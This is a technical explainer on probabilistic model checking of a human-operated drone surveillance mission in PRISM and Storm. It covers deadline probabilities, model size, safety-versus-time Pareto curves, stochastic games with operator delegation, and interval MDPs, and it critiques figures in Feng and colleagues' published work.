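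In these experiments, fatigue adds little to a good operator's mission time, largely because of two invented durations, 10 time units per loiter and 60 per leg. If a loiter also took 60 units, fatigue would add 30 units per waypoint. A planner with a real aircraft would need to measure the ratio of loiter time to leg time before drawing any conclusion about rest breaks.

### Expected time and the chance of meeting a deadline

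A planner whose drone must finish before dark or before its battery runs out needs the probability of finishing in time. Storm accepts queries of this form:

`Pmax=? [ F{"time"}<=400 w1&w2&w6 ]`

This is the largest probability, over all strategies, of covering the three waypoints within 400 time units. The name in braces is needed because a plain `F<=400` in PRISM's logic limits the number of steps, and `image` and `process` each count as a step even though they take no time.

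Two missions with the same expected time can have very different chances of meeting a deadline. On the small map, a skilled operator (average accuracy 0.85) flying the middle route and an unskilled operator (average accuracy 0.258) flying the direct road each take 8.88 units on average.

| Deadline | Skilled operator, middle route | Unskilled operator, direct road |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 26% |
| 8 | 44% | 59% |
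| 9 | 78% | 70% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% |
| 12 | 99% | 88% |

The unskilled operator on the short road is more likely to meet a deadline of 8 units, and the skilled operator is more likely to meet a deadline of 9 or more. The standard deviation of the mission time is 3.3 for the unskilled operator and 1.0 for the skilled one, because the number of bad images at a single stop varies widely when accuracy is low, while the middle route spreads a small risk over five stops.

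If a choice like this came up in the middle of a mission, the best road would depend on how much time was left. Volk and colleagues point out that queries with a time limit need strategies with memory, whereas the expected-time query doesn't. One way to provide this memory is to add the time used so far to the state. All times on the surveillance map are multiples of 10, so a deadline of 400 adds a variable with 41 values and could turn 60,000 states into about 2.5 million. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding the best strategy for a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the length of the input. For example, value iteration needs a million rounds for a distant deadline of a million steps, even though that number has only seven digits.

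Two other measures describe the slow missions without requiring a fixed deadline. A quantile is the time within which a chosen share of missions finish. The 95% quantile is 11 time units for the skilled operator and 16 for the unskilled one. Conditional value-at-risk is the average time over the worst cases. For the slowest 5% of missions, it is 11.6 units for the skilled operator and 18.9 for the unskilled one.

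Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, estimate both measures from random runs. They use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart inequality, which bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution and requires the same number of runs as Okamoto's bound does for a single probability. About 18,400 runs of a fixed strategy are therefore enough to estimate the chance of meeting each possible deadline to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence across all deadlines at once. Sampling is much more attractive for these measures than for expected time, which has no useful guarantee of this kind.

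*Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2023) extends PRISM to also compute the full distribution from the model itself, because expected values can hide rare but very bad outcomes. PRISM's page of the same name hosts the model files, including a drone model adapted from Feng and colleagues' 2016 version of the surveillance mission.

A distribution can also have several peaks, so that hardly any mission takes the average time. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) gives this as one reason to state requirements as a limit with a probability, such as "at most 400 units in at least 95% of missions". The drone's mission time could have several peaks in the earlier case where one workload level lasts for the whole mission.

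### How large the model can get

Each new variable can multiply the number of states by the number of values it takes. The variable ranges declared in PRISM's surveillance file allow about 1.2 billion combinations, but only about 60,000 can occur. The attempt counter affects the number of states more than any other operator variable. Raising the fatigue threshold from 10 to 50 would increase the model to roughly 260,000 states.

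The variable `c`, which records the operator's last choice of road, makes the state space larger than necessary. The drone uses `c` only for the first leg after a checkpoint, but the model keeps its value until the next checkpoint. States that differ only in an old value of `c` behave identically, and resetting `c` at the next image would remove most of these duplicates.

Model checkers can find such duplicates automatically. Bisimulation minimisation merges states that have the same future behaviour, and it removed 95% of the states of Volk and colleagues' board game. In the surveillance model, it could also merge the eight angle points on the way out of each waypoint, and likewise the eight on the way in, if the query is only about time. For a query about danger, the three angle points inside restricted zones would have to stay separate.

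Another approach is to store the table in compressed form. A decision diagram stores repeated patterns only once. Storm's diagram for the board game holds about 45,000 transitions in 946 nodes. How well this works depends on how regular the model is. The 2025 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives the Bluetooth protocol as a good example, with models of more than 10¹⁰ states. The Bluetooth analysis dates from 2006, so there was a precedent for the capacity that Feng and colleagues state for PRISM, but in a very regular system with no choices.

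*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) reports running times for a large drone model. The drone has no human operator. It searches an arena for objects, carries them to a deposit site, and returns to base when its battery runs low. The state records the drone's position, the place where it broke off its search, its current activity, the battery charge, the number of objects still missing and the mission time.

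| Mission | States | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 objects, limit of 500 seconds | 35,649,503 | 77 s |
| 3 objects, limit of 900 seconds | 116,191,709 | 488 s |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, checking one property of the larger model took between 298 and 813 seconds. If time grows in proportion to the number of states, the 60,000-state surveillance model would take less than a second to build and check on the same machine. A planner could then recompute the mission for hundreds of operators in a few minutes. These measurements are ten years old, so current computers would probably be faster.

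Hoffmann and colleagues say that simulating 10,000 runs of the same scenario would take over two weeks, or about two minutes per run. They seem to mean detailed flight simulations rather than random runs through the PRISM model, which should be much faster. The comparison therefore mostly measures how much time abstraction saves, and the detailed simulations were still needed to supply the abstract model's times and probabilities.

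Hoffmann and colleagues also had to round the simulated times to whole numbers. They included rounding up and rounding down as choices in the model, so each result is a range. The drone completes the larger mission with a probability between 0.679 and 0.761. Otherwise, it misses some objects or makes an emergency landing, and it almost never runs out of time. Because at least 24% of missions fail, the expected time to success is infinite, so they instead plot the probability of success by each deadline. This probability starts to rise only after a certain time, because the drone must search part of the arena before it can find all the objects.

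## Checking safety and trading it against time

Road a is the fastest way across the small map, but it also carries the most risk, 5 units. The model has to measure risk as well as time before a planner can judge whether the time saved is worth the risk.

### Two measures of danger

The simplest measure is the probability that the drone enters a restricted zone at all. For the surveillance map the query is

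`Pmax=? [ !roz U (w1&w2&w6) ]`

In PRISM's file, `roz` is true whenever the drone is at r8 or at one of the three angle points inside a zone. `!` means "not" and `U` means "until". The result is therefore the largest probability, over all strategies, of covering the three waypoints without touching a zone on the way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the same pattern for a robot that must reach a goal without crossing a hazard.

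The other measure is the expected number of entries:

`R{"ROZ"}min=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]`

The probability that a drone enters a zone at least once never exceeds the expected number of entries, so a planner who keeps the expected number below 0.1 also keeps the probability below 0.1. The reverse does not hold, because a drone that rarely enters a zone may enter it many times when it does.

The two measures can rank plans differently. To show this, we treat each unit of risk on the small map as one exposure to danger and compare the three useful routes with a plan that chooses between the direct and long routes by coin toss.

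| Plan | Probability of any exposure | Expected exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (a) | 1 | 5 |
| Middle (b, c, e, g, i) | 1 | 2 |
| Long (b, d, f, j) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, direct or long | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The middle route has fewer expected exposures than either the coin toss or the direct route, but judged by probability, the coin toss is safer than the middle route and the direct route is at least as safe.

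The better measure depends on what an exposure does to the drone. If each exposure independently destroys the drone with probability h, then N exposures destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − h)^N. At h = 0.01, the middle route loses 2.0% of drones and the coin toss loses 2.5%, which matches their ranking by expected number of exposures. At h = 0.5, the middle route loses 75% and the coin toss 48%, because the first exposures cause most of the losses and later ones add little. The ranking reverses at about h = 0.15. A modeller could include h in the model, but some missions would then never finish, so the expected mission time would be infinite.

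PRISM's file counts danger differently in the two queries. A drone that arrives at w3 through an angle point inside a zone makes `roz` true, but the reward structure adds 1 only for a leg that starts at such a point, so the arrival adds nothing. The file also keeps the old waypoint and angle while the drone flies along a road. After a drone leaves w3 through a zone, the next leg therefore also counts, although the drone is already outside. Neither behavior affects the fastest or the safest plan for w1, w2 and w6, because those plans never visit w3 or w5.

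For that mission, the first query returns 1 and the second returns 0, so the drone can avoid the zones completely. If it has to cover all six waypoints, its chance of never touching a zone is at most 57%, because it must arrive at both w3 and w5 at random angles and then leave at least one of them.

### Asking about time and danger together

Neither safety query takes account of time, so the strategy it returns may be very slow. Multi-objective checking handles both totals at once. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of query, which look like this for the small map:

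- `multi(R{"time"}<=9 [ C ], R{"risk"}<=2 [ C ])` checks whether some strategy meets both limits.
- `multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"risk"}<=1 [ C ])` finds the smallest expected time among strategies that meet the risk limit.
- `multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"risk"}min=? [ C ])` finds the whole Pareto curve, the set of compromises in which one total can improve only if the other gets worse.

A limit inside `multi` has to hold under only one strategy, whereas a limit on its own, as in the previous section, has to hold under every strategy. PRISM's manual page *Multi-objective properties* also explains that `C` adds up rewards over the entire run instead of stopping at a target. The mission must therefore end in a state where neither total grows any further, such as the finish of the small map.

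The first query is true for a rested operator, because the middle route takes 8.88 units at a risk of 2. It is false for an operator who starts tired and needs 11.40 units on the same route.

For the second query, the model checker returns 10.79 units. Its strategy is to fly to waypoint 1 and then pick road c or road d at random, with probability 1/2 each. Half of the missions take the middle route and half the long one, so the expected risk is exactly 1. Only the long route keeps the risk within 1 on every flight, and with a rested operator it takes 12.71 units.

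Randomising helps because both limits apply to averages. If a strategy picks one plan with probability x and another with probability 1 − x, its expected time and risk are the averages of the two plans' values, weighted by x and 1 − x. On a chart of time against risk, random mixing can therefore reach every point on the straight line between any two plans, so the set of achievable points is convex.

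Whether a planner should accept such a strategy depends on the purpose of the limit of 1, which the query does not take into account. If the limit applies to the average over hundreds of flights, the random choice meets it and saves nearly two units per flight. If the limit is meant to protect the drone on each flight, the strategy breaks it half of the time.

### How the tool finds the curve

The older method writes the whole problem as a linear program, which minimises one weighted sum subject to limits on others. On the small map, let α, β and γ be the probabilities of the direct, middle and long routes. The program then minimises

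(6 + m)α + (8 + 5m)β + (12 + 4m)γ

subject to α + β + γ = 1 and 5α + 2β ≤ 1. (The fourth route, which ends by h and j, is as risky as the middle one and 2 units slower, so it never helps.) For a rested operator the solution is β = γ = 1/2, the strategy above. On a larger map the unknowns are the expected numbers of times that the drone takes each action in each state. The program's size grows only in proportion to the model's, but solving it becomes slow for large models.

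Forejt and colleagues replaced the linear program with a series of single-objective problems. Each problem has one weight for time and one for risk, and value iteration minimises the weighted sum. Here is how this works for a rested operator on the small map.

1. Minimise time alone, which gives the direct route (time 6.18, risk 5).
2. Minimise risk alone, which gives the long route (time 12.71, risk 0).
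3. Draw a line between these two points. Along it, each unit of risk avoided costs 1.31 units of time.
4. Price risk at 1.31 time units and minimise the total. The direct and long routes both cost 12.71, but the middle route costs 8.88 + 2 · 1.31 = 11.49, so it lies below the line and becomes a new corner.
5. Repeat with the line from direct to middle and the line from middle to long. No plan lies below either, so the curve is complete.

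Each round either finds a better plan or proves that none exists for that pair of weights. On larger models, a user can stop early and still have known points on one side of the curve and limits on the other. In Forejt and colleagues' benchmarks, this method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times larger.

According to *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), a deterministic strategy that looks only at the current state can achieve each corner of the curve, but the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the model. It may therefore be necessary to stop before finding them all, so PRISM computes the curve approximately. PRISM also does not support interval iteration for these queries, so the results lack the upper and lower bounds available for a single expected time.

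*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to estimate Pareto curves for models too large to store. Earlier statistical model checkers could evaluate only one property at a time. The method tries only a sample of strategies, so it may miss the best ones. This limitation matters little for a model with 60,000 states, because PRISM can solve it directly.

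### When fatigue removes the middle route

Fatigue increases the expected time of every route on the small map, but by different amounts because the routes have different numbers of stops. The table shows the expected times at each risk, including those for a random mix that takes the direct route with probability 0.4 and the long route with probability 0.6. This mix has an expected risk of 2, the same as the middle route.

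| Operator | Direct (risk 5) | Middle (risk 2) | Long (risk 0) | Mix (expected risk 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 6.18 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 10.09 |
| Tired, f = 0.7 | 6.68 | 11.40 | 14.72 | 11.51 |
| Tired, f = 0.6 | 6.96 | 12.80 | 15.84 | 12.29 |

For a rested operator, the middle route is better than the mix by more than a unit. At f = 0.7 it is only slightly better, and at f = 0.6 it is worse, so the Pareto curve runs straight from the direct route to the long one.

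To find where this happens, compare what it costs to avoid one unit of risk. Switching from the direct to the middle route avoids 3 units and adds 2 + 4m units of time. Switching from the middle to the long route avoids 2 more and adds 4 − m. The middle route stays on the curve only while its first step is the cheaper one:

(2 + 4m)/3 < (4 − m)/2, which gives m < 8/11 ≈ 0.727

Since m = (1 − q)/q, this means an average accuracy above 11/19, or about 0.579. An operator who starts at 0.85 stays above that as long as the fatigue discount f exceeds 0.579/0.85 ≈ 0.681. (The tired operator in the second row has an m of 0.681, but that is a coincidence.)

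So fatigue can change which plan is best as well as how long it takes. The usual discount of 0.7 is just above the boundary, and if a study measured 0.67 instead, the middle route would drop off the planner's list. The boundary is lower for a more accurate operator. With an average accuracy of 0.95, the middle route stays worthwhile down to f = 0.61, while with 0.75 it is worthwhile only if f is above 0.77. If the operator's average accuracy when rested is below 0.579, the middle route is never worthwhile.

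These boundaries assume that fatigue affects the whole mission. If it sets in after three attempts, the operator is still rested for part of the middle route, and the boundary for an accuracy of 0.85 falls from 0.681 to about 0.605.

A planner who won't choose routes at random would keep the middle route up to a much higher value of m. No other single route is both as fast and as safe until m reaches 4, where the long route becomes equally fast. Between 8/11 and 4, only the mix is better than the middle route, and it sends two in five drones down the most dangerous road.

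### The 2015 trade-off

Feng and colleagues computed Pareto curves for covering w1, w2 and w6 on the surveillance map. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, T = 10 and f = 0.7, the fastest strategy takes about 400 time units and makes 0.75 expected zone visits. A strategy with 0 expected visits takes at least 1,040 units. Avoiding zones therefore adds about 850 units, or 14 legs of flight, per expected visit avoided.

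We can reproduce both ends of the curve by hand if the operator picks r7 at w2 half of the time and each of the other three roads one time in six. The fastest strategy flies to w2 first and then reacts to the operator's choice:

- After r7, it flies on through the zone at r8 to w6.
- After r5 or r6, it turns back at the first road point and gets a new choice.
- After r9, it flies back through w1 and reaches w6 by r1 and r2.

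This takes 390 units of flight and about 5 of loitering, and the drone passes through r8 in 75% of missions. The safest strategy also turns back from r7, which lies just outside the zone, and keeps returning to w2 until the operator picks r9. On average the operator has to accept six images there. This strategy takes 1,020 units of flight and roughly 20 of loitering.

Most of the 1,040 units thus come from the loophole described earlier, in which the model draws a new choice from the operator's habits each time the drone turns back. If an operator who picked r7 always picked it again on later returns, the drone could not be guaranteed to avoid the zone. The extra time needed for safety on this chart seems to depend more on how the model treats repeated choices than on the map.

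Feng and colleagues also varied the operator's route habits, accuracy and fatigue. Route habits shifted the curves most and fatigue least. In the hand calculation, which gives a rough idea of scale, the operator accepts an average of 2.75 images on the fastest plan and eight on the safest.

| Operator | Loitering, fastest plan | Loitering, safest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies 0.9 and 0.8, rested | 5 | 14 |
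| The same, tired from the start | 19 | 54 |
| Accuracies 0.5 and 0.4, rested | 34 | 98 |

The operator's habits in picking roads matter far more. In the next table, only the probability of picking r7 at w2 changes, and the remaining probability is divided equally among the other roads. The flight times are for plans that visit w2 first.

| Probability of r7 | Fastest plan | Its expected zone visits | Plan with no visits |
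|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 480 | 0.50 | 780 |
| 0.5 | 390 | 0.75 | 1,020 |
| 0.8 | 328 | 0.92 | 2,100 |

Feng and colleagues describe the shift in their curves as irregular, and the table suggests why. An operator's preference for the dangerous road makes the fast end of the curve faster and the safe end much slower, so the curve stretches rather than just shifting. Accuracy and fatigue mainly shift it sideways, because loitering takes time but adds no zone visits.

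The two operators with fixed habits from the previous section also differ in the danger they face. The first operator's plan uses 8 units of fuel and enters no zone, while the second's uses 5 units and passes through r8. Feng and colleagues suggest that the second operator may lack training or may fail to recognise the danger under high workload.

The second operator always picks r7 at w2 and r3 at w6, which rules out the first operator's route, so a planner cannot treat these plans as two points on one curve and choose the safer. The only way around r8 is to visit w6 first and continue through w5. Even if this operator always picked the right road at w5, that route would use 8 units of fuel and leave a one-in-eight chance of departing through an angle point inside a zone. For this team, retraining the operator may improve safety more than any flight plan.

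### Choosing a point

A person still has to choose a point on the Pareto curve. Feng and colleagues propose showing the curve to the operator, who picks a pair of values, and the tool then generates a matching plan. They cite interviews in which drone experts asked for help with this kind of decision, such as whether getting the target justifies risking the aircraft.

A planner who can name a firm limit can use the second kind of `multi` query instead of computing the whole curve. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning* for vehicles that switch between a controller trained by trial and error and a simpler, safer one. Their "convex query" treats some objectives as hard limits and balances the rest against each other. They report that their tool, which runs on graphics processors,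 handles larger models and more objectives than PRISM or Storm. That could be useful in autonomous driving, where they count up to 95 performance measures for a single simulator.

Another way is to set the weight of time relative to risk in advance. With equal weights, one unit of risk counts as much as one unit of time, and the best plan minimises their sum. On the small map, a rested operator's totals are 11.18 for the direct route, 10.88 for the middle and 12.71 for the long one, so the drone takes the middle route. For an operator who is tired from the start, with f = 0.7, the totals are 11.68, 13.40 and 14.72, so the drone takes the direct route. A tired operator makes every extra stop slower, so the same weights now favour the most dangerous route. Even a discount of 0.94 causes the switch. A planner who wants tired teams to fly more cautiously has to set a limit on risk, because fixed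 weights can make them fly less cautiously.

People also find it hard to give exact weights, so in the 2022 conference paper that the small map comes from, Chen and colleagues let the planner give a range for each weight. In their worked example of a rescue robot, the weight is between 0.2 and 0.7 for the first objective and between 0.5 and 0.9 for risk. Because the two weights must add up to 1, the first can only lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

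The method finds the best plan at each end of the range and records the lowest and highest expected time and risk among them. It then looks for a multi-strategy, a rule that may permit several actions in the same state. The rule must keep every plan that follows it within those bounds while forbidding as few actions as possible. This problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each action gets a 1 if the rule permits it and a 0 if not. A vehicle that finds one road blocked can then take another permitted one without a new calculation.

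With the robot's weights on the small map and time as the first objective, the two ends for a rested operator are the middle and long routes. The bounds are 8.88 to 12.71 for time and 0 to 2 for risk, which rules out road a. For a tired operator, the ends are the direct and long routes, so the risk bounds widen to 0 to 5 and the rule permits every road.

Chen and colleagues tested two ranges for the weight on time, using the small map. With a range of 0.1 to 0.2, the resulting rule left a choice open in only one of the model's 28,401 states. With a range of 0.1 to 1, it left a choice open in 1,496 states. By our count, those are all the states in which this map offers a choice, so the rule forbids nothing. It permits the ending by h and j, which is slower than the normal middle route and no safer. The method bounds time and risk separately, so a plan can satisfy both bounds without being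 a good compromise.

The calculations took 2.2 and 7.8 seconds on a laptop, and at most 44 seconds for the same map with 113,901 states. Size is a poor predictor of solving time, though, since the solver found no answer within an hour for a model of cooperating sensors with only 12,475 states.

The same paper includes a study in which 100 people recruited online planned routes for a robot on a grid, balancing distance, risk and the number of packages collected. Each person stated their preferences by entering percentages, rating each objective, comparing the objectives in pairs, and comparing routes. The spread of the four answers gave the range for each weight. On three maps, the participants then compared a route based on their own preferences with an arbitrary one that violated those preferences, without knowing which was which.

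Participants chose the route that was based on their preferences 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also rated it as more accurate and more satisfying. They had no clear overall preference between a single route and a multi-strategy, although 71% of answers called the multi-strategy more informative and 56% called it more satisfying.

The last result is weak. The published test statistics are consistent with treating the 300 answers as independent, but each person gave three. The p-value is 0.038, so correcting for this could make the difference statistically insignificant. The 63% result is more reliable, but it is a modest lead over a route chosen to go against people's wishes. The participants also judged drawings of routes without flying a mission, and none of them had to weigh an aircraft's safety against a deadline while tired.

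## When the operator's route choices have no known probabilities

The operator's road choices shifted the trade-off curves more than accuracy or fatigue did, and their probabilities are also the hardest of the operator's parameters to estimate. By Okamoto's bound, a planner needs 185 logged choices to estimate the probability of one road to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. If an operator passes w2 once or twice per mission, that takes about a hundred missions or more, all on the same map. The log also records only past choices. According to PRISM's notes on the drone model, such a distribution may be difficult to enforce as well as to obtain. Feng and colleagues add that an operator may occasionally give the drone a new task when something unforeseen happens.

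The alternative is to give these choices no probabilities and look for the plan that does best whatever roads the operator picks. This requires a stochastic game instead of an MDP.

### The mission as a game

A stochastic game is an MDP whose states belong to different players. With two players it is a tuple

G = (S, (S₁, S₂), s̄, A, δ)

where the drone chooses the action in the states of S₁ and the operator in those of S₂. Everything else is as before, so workload and image quality remain random. In PRISM's game file, a variable `pl` records whose turn it is. Each player has a strategy, σ₁ for the drone and σ₂ for the operator, and fixing both turns the game into a Markov chain.

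The value of the game for expected time is

V = min over σ₁ of max over σ₂ of E(time under σ₁ and σ₂)

The game's value is the best expected time that the drone can guarantee against every operator strategy. (Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum.) Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that these games are determined, which means that swapping the minimum and the maximum gives the same value. Knowing the operator's strategy in advance would therefore not let the drone guarantee a better time.

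The query for the three-waypoint mission becomes

`<<p1>> R{"time"}min=? [ Fc w1&w2&w6 ]`

where `<<p1>>` names the player who needs a strategy, here the drone. The `c` after `F` means that a path which never reaches the target counts with whatever time it accumulates.

Value iteration needs one change. The drone's states keep the update from the MDP, with its minimum over actions, while the operator's states take the maximum:

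V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) ] if s is in S₂

Versions with guaranteed error bounds also exist for games. In theory, games are harder than MDPs. Model checking for a simple target takes time polynomial in the size of an MDP, but for games the problem is in NP ∩ coNP and no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

### Worst case does not mean hostile

Some games of this kind include an adversary. In *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019), for instance, an attacker tampers with the drone's GPS sensor. Feng and colleagues use the worst case because they are unable, or unwilling, to restrict what the operator may do, not because they assume the operator is an adversary.

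For expected time to a target, Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and use no randomness. An operator who always takes the same road out of w2, perhaps for a good reason, can therefore do as much harm as one who deliberately works against the drone.

An operator who wants the mission to succeed could also have their own objective. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe games in which each player has a separate objective and the tool looks for an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The drone might minimise time while the operator minimises zone entries. This approach replaces the unknown probabilities with an assumed goal and assumes that the operator pursues that goal without mistakes.

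### Why the operator must sometimes delegate

Suppose the drone has just reached w2, only w6 is left, and every image is good. Let x be the time still to go. Road r7 takes 180 units, and r9 takes 300, because the drone can fly on through w1. From r5 or r6 the drone can turn back and ask again, which costs 120 units and then x once more. With the operator free to choose, the update is

x ← max(180, 300, 120 + x)

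Starting from 0, this gives 300, 420, 540 and so on, rising by 120 in every round.

Feng and colleagues saw that an operator with full control at the checkpoints could send the drone round in circles forever. They call such solutions unrealistic and rule them out with a delegation probability, written here as d. After each good image at a checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with probability d and otherwise picks any road. This single number is easier to estimate than a distribution over roads at every checkpoint because it does not depend on the map. A planner could estimate it by counting how often an operator delegated in training or on past missions.

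With delegation, the drone takes r7 whenever it gets the choice, and the worst operator picks r5 or r6 whenever it doesn't. If ℓ is the average loiter time per accepted image, then

x = ℓ + 180d + (1 − d)(120 + x), which gives x = 60 + (120 + ℓ)/d

Adding the first image at w1 and the two legs to w2 gives the value of the whole game:

V = 180 + ℓ + (120 + ℓ)/d

Visiting w6 first would take 60 units longer. The next table uses accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 without fatigue, so ℓ is 1.76. Its last column is for a plan that never enters a zone. That plan turns back from r7 as well and takes r9 when it has the choice.

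| Delegation probability | Fastest guaranteed time | Guaranteed time with no zone visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | 425 |
| 0.8 | 334 | 456 |
| 0.6 | 385 | 506 |
| 0.5 | 425 | 547 |
| 0.4 | 486 | 608 |
| 0.2 | 791 | 912 |
| 0.1 | 1,399 | 1,521 |

The 2015 chart of expected time against delegation probability shows the same trend. It covers probabilities from 0.4 to 1, and its time axis runs from 300 to 500 units, which fits the second column well. Halving the delegation probability nearly doubles the part of the mission time that depends on it, so the last few interventions add much more time than the first few.

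Feng and colleagues also varied the fatigue discount f. Their curves for different discounts never cross, which they explain by saying that fatigue affects only the loiter time and is independent of delegation. But the time fatigue adds does depend on delegation, because the operator has to accept 1 + 1/d images on average, or two at full delegation and 3.5 at d = 0.4. For f = 0.2, a threshold of 0 and d = 0.4, the mission should take about 611 time units, but the coding error in the game file noted earlier reduces this to 500, the top of the chart's axis.

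The trade-off curves between time and danger get worse as delegation falls. Less delegation shifts the whole curve towards longer missions, but in the table, avoiding the zone always adds about 122 units of time.

In the ordinary MDP, avoiding zones took about 1,040 units with an operator who picked r9 one time in six. In the game, it takes only 547 units at d = 0.5, even against the worst possible operator. This comparison is unfair to the MDP because delegation guarantees the drone whichever road its plan needs with probability d, which here is one half rather than one in six. At d = 1/6, the safe plan takes the same time in both models. The game with delegation is therefore more pessimistic than an MDP only if the operator would have picked the needed road with probability greater than d.

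### The figure for an operator who never delegates

Feng and colleagues report an expected mission time of around 3,500 units with no delegation, and offer it as evidence that performance is worse in a game than with fixed probabilities. On PRISM's posted map, the operator seems able to keep the mission from ever ending.

In the first example, a drone flies to w2 before w6. The operator chooses r5 or r6 each time the drone is at w2, and r4 or w4 each time it is at w5.

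| Place | Who chooses | Where the drone can go next |
|---|---|---|
| w2 | operator | r5, r6 |
| r5 | drone | w2, r4 |
| r4 | drone | r5, w5 |
| w5 | operator | r4, w4 |
| w4 | drone | w3, w5 |
| w3 | drone | r6, w4 |
| r6 | drone | w2, w3 |

Every place in the last column is also in the first, so the drone never gets out, and w6 is not among them.

If the drone starts with w6 instead, the operator picks r3 at w6 and again at w5. r3 leads only to w5 and w6, so the drone stays among those three places and never reaches w2. A drone that visits neither w2 nor w6 doesn't complete the mission either.

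Each circuit includes at least two legs of 60 units, and the file gives the drone no way to wait without adding time before the mission is over. The accumulated time therefore has no limit, and the value of the game is infinite. The formula for V gives the same result, since V grows without bound as d approaches 0. V reaches 3,500 units when d is about 0.037, or one choice in 27.

The paper's endless loop runs through w2, w6 and w5. A drone stuck in it can't complete a mission to cover all six waypoints, but it can complete this mission, because the loop passes both w2 and w6. The habits that do trap the drone are fairly ordinary, and each of the two fictional operators described earlier has one of them. The cautious one always picks r5 at w2, and the other always picks r3 at w6.

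The paper's charts don't agree with the figure of 3,500 either. One shows trade-off curves for several delegation probabilities, including one labelled 0.0, on a time axis that ends at 1,200. Another uses a delegation probability of 0.1 and has a time axis that ends at 1,100, although on the posted map even the fastest plan takes about 1,400 time units at that probability. The abstract of the 2016 journal version by Feng and colleagues describes the same method and case study but gives no mission times to check the figure against.

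Anyone with the file can test the trap directly:

`<<p1>> Pmax=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]`

This query computes the highest probability of completing the mission that the drone can guarantee. If the trace above is right, the answer is 0 with `del` set to 0, and 1 with any positive value. It makes sense to run it before any query about expected time. According to PRISM's manual, expected total rewards in the trade-off query for games also require a stopping game, one that ends with probability 1 under all strategies. With no delegation, the operator alone can break that condition, and even with delegation the drone could break it by shuttling between r1 and r2.

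Feng and colleagues report that missions get longer as delegation falls, and that trend doesn't depend on the 3,500 figure. But I would not quote 3,500 as the effect of dropping the fixed probabilities.

### Sets of allowed habits

A planner usually knows something about an operator's choices, but rarely their exact distribution. For this case, Feng and colleagues propose an admissible operating region, a set of distributions that the operator may follow at a checkpoint. With three roads X, Y and Z, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners represent always picking X, always picking Y and always picking Z. The unrestricted game allows every point in the triangle, while an MDP allows only one. An operating region lies between these extremes and could be, for example, a smaller triangle with corners p₁, p₂ and p₃.

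The smaller triangle is easy to build into a game. The operator picks a corner instead of a road, and the model then draws the road from that corner's distribution. The operator can reach every point in the triangle by picking corners at random. The corners may come from one operator's behaviour on different days or from several operators whom the same plan has to suit.

Feng and colleagues suggest directed refinement, which shrinks the region where it limits the mission's performance. The planner solves the game, finds the limiting corner, collects data about that part of the operator's behaviour, and solves the game again, repeating until the guaranteed performance is good enough.

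On the three-waypoint mission, the first bottleneck is at w2, where the worst cases are an operator who always picks r5 and one who always picks r6. If the operator is known to pick r7 or r9 at least half the time, the guaranteed time falls from infinity to a finite number.

| What the planner knows about choices at w2 | Guaranteed expected time |
|---|---|
| nothing | infinite |
| r7 or r9 at least 50% of the time | 547 |
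| the same, and r7 at least 40% | 450 |
| r7 exactly 50%, each other road one time in six | 395 |

These times assume that the drone visits w2 first and turns back from r5 and r6. It then never has to leave w5 or w6 during the mission, so data about the operator's choices there would not improve any of the guarantees in the table. Logging all three checkpoints equally would therefore waste two-thirds of the effort.

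### Intervals and robust MDPs

The general form of this idea is a robust MDP, which attaches a set of allowed distributions to each state and action in place of a single one. Its Bellman equation has a maximum inside the minimum:

V(s) = min over a of max over μ in Δ(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + Σ μ(s′) · V(s′) ]

Here Δ(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions. The maximum represents the operator's choice, so a robust MDP is a game in which the opponent can choose probabilities only within limits.

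In an interval MDP, the limits are a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. This form suits numbers estimated from data, since a confidence interval can go straight into the model. PRISM's *Autonomous drone*, a tutorial, gives the syntax:

`[a] x=0 -> [0.8,0.9]:(x'=0) + [0.1,0.2]:(x'=1);`

Suppose that training logs put the probability of r7 at w2 between 0.4 and 0.6, and that of each other road between 0.1 and 0.25. To find the worst distribution, a solver starts every road at its lower bound, which uses up 0.7, and then gives the remaining 0.3 to the slowest roads until they reach their upper bounds. On this map r5 and r6 are the slowest, so each rises to 0.25, while r7 stays at 0.4 and r9 at 0.1. This distribution gives the guaranteed time of 450 units in the table. The most favourable distribution within the same intervals gives 364 units. The solver sorts the roads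 again in every round, because their order can change as the values do.

An interval can also describe the operator's accuracy, though it affects the calculation less. If average accuracy lies between 0.8 and 0.9, the worst case for mission time is 0.8 on every attempt.

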